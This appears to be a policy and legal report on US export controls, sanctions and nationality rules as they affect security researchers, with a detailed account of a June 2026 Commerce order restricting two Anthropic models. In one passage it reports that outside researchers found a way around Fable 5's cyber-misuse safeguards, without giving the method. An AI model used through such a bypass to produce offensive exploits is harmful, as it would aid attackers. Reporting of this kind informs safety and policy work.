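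Eligibility for the exemption depends mainly on the organisations involved. An American exporter must have registered with the State Department, and an Australian or British recipient must be an "authorized user" approved by its own government and the State Department. The transfer must stay within the three countries' territory, and a separate list excludes the most sensitive items, including some missile technology. An older defence trade treaty with Australia used a similar list. The eCFR still defines an "AUS community" as Australian government bodies and private facilities that appear on a State Department website at the time of each transfer, so the United States can remove a facility without renegotiating the treaty.

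A 2024 addition to section 126.18 lets Australian and British citizens who are also citizens of another country receive the controlled material if they work for an authorized user, hold a clearance from Australia, the UK or the US equivalent to US Secret or higher, and are in one of those three countries. Members of the three countries' armed forces may be elsewhere if they are on official duty.

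An engineer in Adelaide with both Australian and Indian citizenship may need a Secret clearance to work on an unclassified design that her colleague with only Australian citizenship can use without one. Her second nationality raises a concern that individual vetting is enough to resolve. If she were a permanent resident with only Indian citizenship, this provision would not help her, and her employer would need another exemption or a licence. A freelancer would be outside the exemption unless he became an authorized user himself.

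New Zealand and Canada are outside this group despite being in the Five Eyes, although Canada has an older ITAR exemption of its own. Governments that trust each other with intelligence have evidently decided case by case what else to share, so an AI company that used a list of allied countries would have to decide which group of allies to include.

### What the Five Eyes governments have said about AI

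On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to business leaders. They predicted that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, would fundamentally change both attack and defence within months. Their advice was mostly familiar: patching faster, replacing software that no longer gets updates, limiting who can reach critical systems, and preparing for a break-in. They also urged organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier. They did not discuss who should get the most capable models or whether a researcher's nationality should matter.

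G7 leaders had come closer to that question the week before, at their summit in France from 15 to 17 June. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give countries other than the United States access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. RUSI noted that an executive order earlier that month provided for companies to voluntarily show certain models to the US government before any other trusted partner saw them.

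In August, at the Five Country Ministerial (2026) in Sydney, Five Eyes interior and security ministers agreed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support innovation and strengthen cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. Their communiqué does not specify whether the access is for government agencies, companies or individual researchers, and it does not mention security clearances. The analyst in Bristol can use her British clearance to read an American Secret document if both governments agree, but the clearance gives her no right to use a restricted American AI model.

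## How export controls treat security researchers by nationality

Vulnerability researchers mostly use and share unclassified information, so many of them never need a clearance. In the United States, export controls govern the sensitive part of that information, and they can apply even to a conversation between two colleagues in a U.S. office. Export controls also classify people differently than clearance rules do, so some foreigners who could not get a clearance are treated as Americans under export law.

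### Which country a person counts as

US export law has two main branches. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department's ITAR, the arms rules relaxed for AUKUS members, cover weapons and the technical data behind them. If commercial security research is controlled at all, it normally falls under the EAR, but a hacking tool built for an intelligence service can fall under ITAR. Information that anyone can read, such as a published paper, is generally outside both.

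Both branches include deemed exports. The EAR text on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Letting the person read the code or explaining the technology aloud counts as a release. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. An engineer in Seattle can therefore give a foreign colleague a compiled program to use in the office but may need a licence before showing her its source code.

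Both branches define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum, while tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats are foreign persons. The ITAR definition, in eCFR's *Foreign person*, also covers any company that is not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States.

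The EAR and ITAR differ in how they determine a foreign person's country. The EAR uses the country where she most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residence. If that is unclear, exporters should ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to its *Deemed exports* guidance. The bureau looks at her family, professional, financial and employment ties. The legal database Lexaris reproduces the ITAR arms rules as they stood in September 2026. They treat a release to her as an export to every country where she holds or has ever held citizenship, or has permanent residence.

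The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) would treat a researcher who was born in Iran, became a Swedish citizen and now works in Berlin differently. If an American shows her controlled source code in Las Vegas, the EAR treat it as an export to Sweden, or to Germany if she has since become a permanent resident there. If the American shares controlled technical data about a military system, ITAR treats it as an export to Iran as well, even if Iran has let her give up her Iranian citizenship, because ITAR also counts past citizenships.

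The State Department has had doubts about counting former citizenships. In the Federal Register (2016), it confirmed that they count, after a commenter asked how far back an exporter has to enquire. In February 2022, the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) proposed changing the definition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, a trade law firm's summary, reports that the department had concluded from experience that a former citizenship should not automatically make a release an export to that country. More than four years after the proposal, the rule still counts former citizenships.

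The EAR test is easier to apply because it considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, but that status may not be the most important one. Under this test, an engineer who spent thirty years in Shanghai and got Canadian permanent residence last spring counts as Canadian, while a British engineer who later became a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. Neither test works well for a stateless person, who may have no citizenship to check.

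### How a control on spyware reached bug reports

Export law first singled out hacking tools in December 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their common list. The group now has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Israel. Each member puts the list into its own law.

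The members wanted to restrict companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. They defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

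Most of the trouble came from the word "technology," which in export law includes know-how. Someone explaining how to exploit a flaw may also be explaining how to develop intrusion software. A researcher helping a vendor reproduce a bug can pass on much the same information as a spyware company training a secret police force.

The European Union adopted the control at the end of 2014. BIS proposed a stricter version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused one for products that had or supported zero-day exploits. Google told BIS that it would probably need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, and argued that its engineers should be able to discuss intrusion software wherever they were. The deemed-export rule would have created the same problem inside American offices. A security team in California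 with an Indian and a French member might have needed licences before the whole team could look at an exploit.

The law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* reports that the proposed rule drew more than 300 public comments, many arguing that it was broad enough to undermine legitimate security work. If the proposal had been in force in 2026, Calif might have needed a licence before showing its working exploit to PHP's maintainers abroad. It would not have needed one to publish the exploit, because the EAR does not cover published information. The proposal would thus have put the heaviest burden on private reporting, the safest way to handle an unpatched flaw.

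The control also did less about spyware than its supporters had hoped. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence after the EU rules took effect and revoked it only in 2016, months after a leak had exposed the company's customers. Licensing might still work, because a government could have refused the licence. But a control on technology restricts spyware sellers only if their own governments are willing to refuse them licences, even though it restricts careful firms immediately.

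BIS withdrew its proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate in 2016 and 2017. Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bug bounty programmes, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members agreed two exemptions from the technology control. One is for vulnerability disclosure, which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. The other is for cyber incident response, which covers exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for dealing with an attack.

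Both exemptions depend on what the recipient does and why the sender is sharing the information, and neither mentions nationality. A researcher in Hanoi can send an American vendor an account of how to exploit its product, and the vendor's engineers can send their analysis back. The exemptions probably don't cover two researchers comparing exploits for a product that neither of them maintains, or anyone selling an exploit to a broker. A session with a restricted AI model is harder to classify. If a freelancer uses the model to learn how to build an exploit, the information passes from the AI company to someone who isn't responsible for fixing the flaw, even if he plans to report it.

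### The American exception for cybersecurity items

The United States finally adopted the intrusion-software control in an interim rule in October 2021. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified it by saying the controlled items could be used for surveillance, espionage and disruption. BIS made the final changes that May in *Information Security Controls* (2022).

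The rule came with a large exception, License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send most of these items to most recipients without applying for a licence. ACE also covers equipment for monitoring internet traffic. Its terms depend on the lettered groups into which the Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts 47 countries and territories in Group D, which has subgroups for different concerns, including D:1 for national security and D:5 for arms embargoes. China is in both. Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The table follows the text of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in force in August 2026.

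| Recipient | Does ACE cover the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a Group E country, or a national of one who receives technology or source code elsewhere | No |
| A government end user of any Group D country | No, apart from some incident response and police work with partners such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient located in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China or Vietnam | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or, for intrusion-software items, if the recipient is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary |
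| A private individual from a D:1 or D:5 country who receives technology or source code in the United States | Yes |
| A private or government recipient in a country outside Groups D and E, such as Germany | Yes |

ACE is unavailable to an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. This restriction does not rule out an authorised penetration test, in which a client pays testers to break in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) addresses many practical questions about such work, including one from a tester who writes some software during the test and carries other tools to clients on a laptop.

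The term "government end user" includes local authorities, state-run research institutes, international organisations, and anyone acting on behalf of a government body. A power company or an airport counts if a government owns at least 25 percent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. Banks, insurers and civil medical institutions do not count, even if a state owns them. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept's New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) notes that BIS added a list of examples in the final rule and distinguished more sensitive government users from less sensitive ones.

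A freelancer may therefore need to know where a foreign client is based, who owns it and what it does. If he tests the defences of a private firm in Riyadh, the ACE licence exception will normally cover the tools he sends. If the client is a water utility and the Saudi state owns a quarter of it, he needs a licence or another exception. His own nationality does not affect whether he needs a licence.

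BIS can also change the groups quickly. On 14 July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates out of Group D and into A:5, a group of favoured partners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Emirati government bodies therefore appear to be eligible now for cybersecurity items under ACE, and that BIS did not draw attention to this. Only five years earlier, three former American intelligence and military operatives had agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US charges, including ITAR violations, over their hacking work for an Emirati company. The ban on knowingly supplying tools for unauthorised hacking still applies to the Emirates, but exporters no longer have to ask the US government first.

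Country groups therefore partly reflect diplomatic relations. An AI company that used them to decide which researchers to trust would have changed its view of Emirati officials in July without learning anything new about them.

### Three researchers

Suppose an American security firm has export-controlled source code for a platform that builds and delivers exploits. It wants to share the code with three researchers, all in private practice and doing authorised testing.

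The first researcher is a German citizen in Berlin. Sending her the code is an ordinary export to Germany, which ACE covers. The exporter has to consider where she is and whom she works for. Citizenship matters if she shows the code to an Iranian colleague in the same office, because the EAR treat that as a re-export to Iran unless he has since become a citizen or permanent resident of another country. The exporter would need a licence or an exemption to send her military technical data, which is controlled under ITAR.

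Foreign employers have another way to share technology covered by the EAR with staff of several nationalities. Among other conditions, the person must be a regular employee, and the employer must have safeguards against diversion to unauthorised users or uses. Either a security clearance from the host government or screening for foreign contacts can meet another of the conditions. A German clearance can therefore help an employee in Germany qualify under American export law, but it doesn't help freelancers, because they aren't regular employees.

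An Iranian citizen who lives in San Diego and has a green card is not a foreign person under US export controls, so a firm can show her source code as freely as it could show it to a US citizen. It can also show her technical data covered by ITAR. Under the clearance system, though, she still counts as Iranian, so she could get at most a Limited Access Authorization, and only for information that the United States would release to Iran.

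If she were in San Diego on a student visa instead, releasing the code to her would be an export to Iran. ACE would not cover it, so the firm would need a licence. Even with her green card, she can't take the code to Tehran on a laptop, because that is an actual export and her status in the United States makes no difference.

Some employers exclude permanent residents or place extra burdens on them. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its hiring checks. The company had combined its export-control checks with its right-to-work checks, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport, which the law did not require. US law also limits hiring discrimination based on citizenship status, so an employer that hires only citizens for export-controlled work may break that law while trying to comply with export controls.

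A Chinese citizen working in Austin on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, so releasing controlled cybersecurity code to her is a "deemed export" to China. License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) still covers the release, because its limits on private recipients in China don't apply to deemed exports. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on foreign staff at AI companies, says that the exceptions for nationals of partner countries have no counterpart for Chinese nationals. That fairly describes much controlled technology, but not the cybersecurity items that ACE covers.

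Her position is less secure than the German's. If she visits her parents in Shenzhen and opens the code there, she becomes a private recipient in China, and ACE no longer covers her general research. If she is in Austin as a visiting scholar on behalf of a state research institute, she may count as a government end user. For other controlled technology, her employer may have to apply for a licence in her name, submit her résumé, and keep her off the work while it waits for a decision. For ITAR data, the State Department's policy is to refuse a licence.

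A green card would remove all of these obstacles inside the United States. Export law doesn't consider birthplace here, but how long she waits for a green card depends partly on where she was born, because American immigration quotas normally go by country of birth. A Chinese citizen born in Lisbon might therefore stop being a foreign person under export law years before one born in Wuhan.

AI models make these cases harder to manage. Just Security argues that a model's output can sometimes be controlled technology, and that a company can't always know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or ITAR. An employee testing an unreleased model's cyber abilities might receive controlled information just by running the test. The State Department's 2016 notice helps a little because it confirmed that a release happens when a foreign person actually accesses technical data, not when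 they are merely able to. An AI company could therefore log and check what a model produces instead of assuming that everyone with an account has received everything the model might generate.

### What the law required and what firms did

The clearest case of export controls keeping researchers away from a contest came in 2015, when HP cancelled the mobile Pwn2Own contest planned for that November in Tokyo. At Pwn2Own, researchers break into phones and computers in front of an audience, and the sponsor buys their exploits and reports the flaws to the vendors. HP, the sponsor, cited the difficulty of getting export and import licences in real time in Wassenaar countries. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the host conference, said that HP had spent more than a million dollars on legal advice.

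HP withdrew because it couldn't work out in time whether it needed a licence. No government had ordered it to cancel. Japan had put the 2013 control into law, and an exploit demonstrated in Tokyo and bought by an American company might well have needed a licence, but the American rule was still only a proposal. Researchers of every nationality lost the chance to take part in the event. The 2017 exemptions address part of this problem, since the sponsor passes the flaws on to vendors.

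Chinese teams left the same contest because of their own government's restrictions, not American export law. They had won many of its prizes in 2016 and 2017 but were absent from the Vancouver event in March 2018. The organisers explained that some countries no longer allowed their researchers to take part in foreign exploit contests. Later that year, a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu.

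Sanctions affect researchers more directly than export controls do, because they can block payments. Export controls restrict items and technology, while sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs, can ban almost any dealings with a place or a listed person. The sanctions on Iran depend mainly on whether someone lives there, so an American company can generally pay a bug bounty to an Iranian citizen who has settled in Toronto but not to one who lives in Iran.

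In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American bug bounty platform HackerOne suspended payments to researchers in Russia, Belarus and the occupied parts of Ukraine. Some researchers in the rest of Ukraine also couldn't withdraw their money, and the chief executive, Mårten Mickos, apologised to them. At the time, American law banned nearly all dealings with Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, and with banks, companies and people on US sanctions lists. It did not generally ban payments to private individuals in Russia. HackerOne had legal reasons to block some payments, and few banks would handle others, but it had no legal duty to freeze the earnings of researchers in Kyiv.

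GitHub, the code-hosting service where many researchers publish their tools, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019. It based the restrictions on location and residence, not citizenship, and let people appeal. Users there lost access to paid services and private projects but could still use public projects. The law required restrictions, though not permanent ones. In January 2021, after about two years of effort, GitHub announced that the US Treasury had given it a licence to restore full service to developers in Iran.

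Broad initial screening can exclude people whom a restriction doesn't cover. In October 2024, the maintainers of the Linux operating system removed about a dozen developers, most of them with Russian email addresses, from their official list, citing unspecified compliance requirements. James Bottomley, a senior developer, later explained that the restriction concerned people who worked for companies under US sanctions or controlled by sanctioned companies. The removals had treated email addresses as a proxy for employers, but developers who could show that they didn't work for such a company could return.

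In most of these cases, the organisation excluded more people than the law required. It often lacked the information to tell who was prohibited, and it faced penalties for admitting a prohibited person but usually none for turning away a permitted one. An AI company has the same incentives, so if a government gave it a narrow nationality rule that it couldn't check, it would probably apply a broader one.

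### Remote computing and company headquarters

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that depends on the nationality of companies rather than people. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the limits on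 physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. An exception covers commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social networks use to suggest things to users.

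This test depends on which state controls the employer, regardless of the researcher's citizenship. It covers a German who works for the Munich branch of a Shenzhen company, but not a Chinese citizen who works for a firm owned and based in Munich. The rule has little direct effect on independent researchers, because a freelancer has no headquarters and no individual bounty hunter would use anything like 760 chips.

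It is also not a general rule about who may use an American AI model. In the same document, BIS formally repealed a never-enforced January 2025 control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In June, the government had briefly required a licence for any foreign person to access two of Anthropic's models, which showed that it could still act against particular models. But the standing regulations do not list which nationalities may or may not use a cyber-capable model through an online account.

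### China's draft controls

China proposed AI export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the commerce ministry's draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents, computing clusters and AI for offensive cyber operations. The ministry said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register any export of a listed technology in advance.

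The draft would restrict Chinese companies that want to install controlled models on servers abroad, but not foreigners who use the models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. A researcher in Lagos could therefore still use a hosted Chinese model to look for flaws, provided the company running it accepted her as a customer.

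## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's two newest models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in a letter, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for releasing such models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days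 before other "trusted partners" got the model, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no nationality condition for partners. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

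The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models and left its older ones running.

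### Whom the letter covered

Anthropic and many news outlets described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals". The term ordinarily includes anyone without US citizenship, so a permanent resident reading the news could reasonably have thought the order covered her.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, used the narrower term "foreign person". It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of the models, including a deemed export, to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay, reads "foreign person" in its usual EAR sense, which excludes permanent residents, protected refugees and people granted asylum.

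The letter also required a licence for exports to any destination. Anthropic therefore seems to have needed a licence to serve an American working abroad, but not to serve an Iranian with a green card in California.

| User | Location | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Ohio | No |
| US citizen | Berlin | Apparently yes, as an export to Germany |
| Iranian citizen with a green card | San Diego | No |
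| Refugee or person with US asylum | Chicago | No |
| Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa | Austin | Yes |
| British citizen | Bristol | Yes |
| Anthropic employee on a temporary work visa | San Francisco | Yes |

The last row includes any foreign staff who worked on the safeguards that the government wanted Anthropic to fix.

### Why Americans lost access too

At first, none of these distinctions helped anyone. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Network location could not establish nationality, because an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle connects from the same place as the American at the next desk.

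Many requests also come from customers' software rather than from a person logged in to Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that customers build the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. These send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors as well as that of its own account holders. This should have been easier for Mythos 5, because only a few known organisations had it, but each would still have had to check its own staff.

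According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had a reason to exclude more people than the law required. HackerOne and the Linux maintainers had the same reason, but neither had excluded everyone.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to people who proved their status. It would have had to collect passports and green cards from a large part of its customer base, which it said numbered hundreds of millions of people.

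### The 26 June exemption and the withdrawal

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and "their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) put the list at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

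The exemption made a person's employer matter more than her nationality. A Chinese engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5 if her employer gave her access. An independent American bounty hunter still could not, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved organisations. The export order itself had never covered him at home. Commerce apparently trusted the listed organisations to supervise their foreign staff. It took the same approach to Anthropic, whose foreign employees had been under the ban for two weeks.

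On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that his letter attributes to Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce may impose the requirement again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane's lawyers were not neutral, because they represented a company that sued over the order, but the passage they quote leaves the decision entirely to Commerce.

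As its part of the arrangement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement also inconvenienced legitimate users of every nationality.

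None of these published commitments requires Anthropic to check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### Is using a model an export?

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" notice and relied on two legal powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a notice to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export.

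One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four House members, two from each party, questioned its use in a letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The same section requires interagency consultation and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control. The members asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

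The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the letter applied to every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a Russian intelligence service might work through a front company anywhere, but this would better justify restricting unknown customers abroad than barring a Canadian in Anthropic's own office.

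Both powers apply only if Commerce is controlling the export of an item. A model's weights probably count as technology, and copying them abroad would be an export. But customers do not receive the weights. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's computers.

BIS had considered similar services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that remote access to software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website when it issued the Anthropic letter. In 2016 BIS added that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

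The same problem applies to the deemed-export rule, which also requires a release of technology or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply the rule to someone who sees only a model's answers. If there was no release, Commerce had no authority under that rule over foreign users inside the United States.

Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this. Someone with enough access could therefore copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The Harvard essay replies that an engineer can also work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing a compiled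 program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a narrower theory, close to Just Security's point that a model's output can be controlled technology. This theory fits vulnerability research better, since a model might explain how to build a controlled hacking tool. But it would not support the June letter, which restricted all use of the two models, including ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet help. A control on particular answers would also have to account for the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions.

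The *Remote Access Security Act*, which Congress has been considering, would give BIS a clearer power by extending the 2018 law to remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, which lists no Senate vote. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, describes the bill as closing a loophole. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have the power it used against Anthropic. The bill is good evidence for this but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already claims.

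The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. The sanctions law protects the free movement of "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion argued that this protection also covered Fable 5.

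Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI services without warning or evidence. The government kept its reading of the law without having to defend it, and the next company to get such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

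### The case for the order, and the objections

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, and millions of people could use it. If the safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service could have used those abilities through an ordinary account. Nobody could have taken back the exploits the service built while officials waited for a full investigation, and export law let Commerce act the same day.

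Officials also say they tried a softer approach first. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of not taking the government's concerns seriously. Officials told the network that Amazon and five other companies had found a route to the model's full cyber abilities. Other sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. A voluntary system depends on companies cooperating when officials raise an alarm, and on this account Anthropic had not. A source close to the company disputes this, saying that executives contacted the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. The source said that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

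Anthropic's main reply was that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new, because its tests found that several weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. If so, the order did not delay attackers, who could switch to another model, but it did deprive defenders of the most capable one. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards on its models extraordinarily strong. The company does not oppose government power to block dangerous releases, but it wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical evidence. It argued that applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

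On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Officials described a much more serious bypass, but Commerce has not released its technical assessment, so outsiders cannot check whether the government knew something that Anthropic's tests missed. The House members asked for that assessment and for any comparison with other models.

Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites this history as a reason not to trust the administration. But it accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might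 have done the same. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They were acting partly in their own interest, since their teams used such models, but they were also the defenders the order was meant to protect.

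RUSI notes that Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations, on the same day that Trump signed the executive order. Ten days later, the letter meant that Anthropic needed a licence for a British hospital just as it did for a Russian intelligence officer. RUSI argues that the cut-off strengthened the case for allies to have AI that they control and the United States cannot switch off. It cites a British industry group, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that had just announced plans for a sovereign model. Poorer countries may turn instead to open models, many of which are Chinese. Researchers who run such models on their own computers are not subject to American vetting, monitoring or account closure.

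### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

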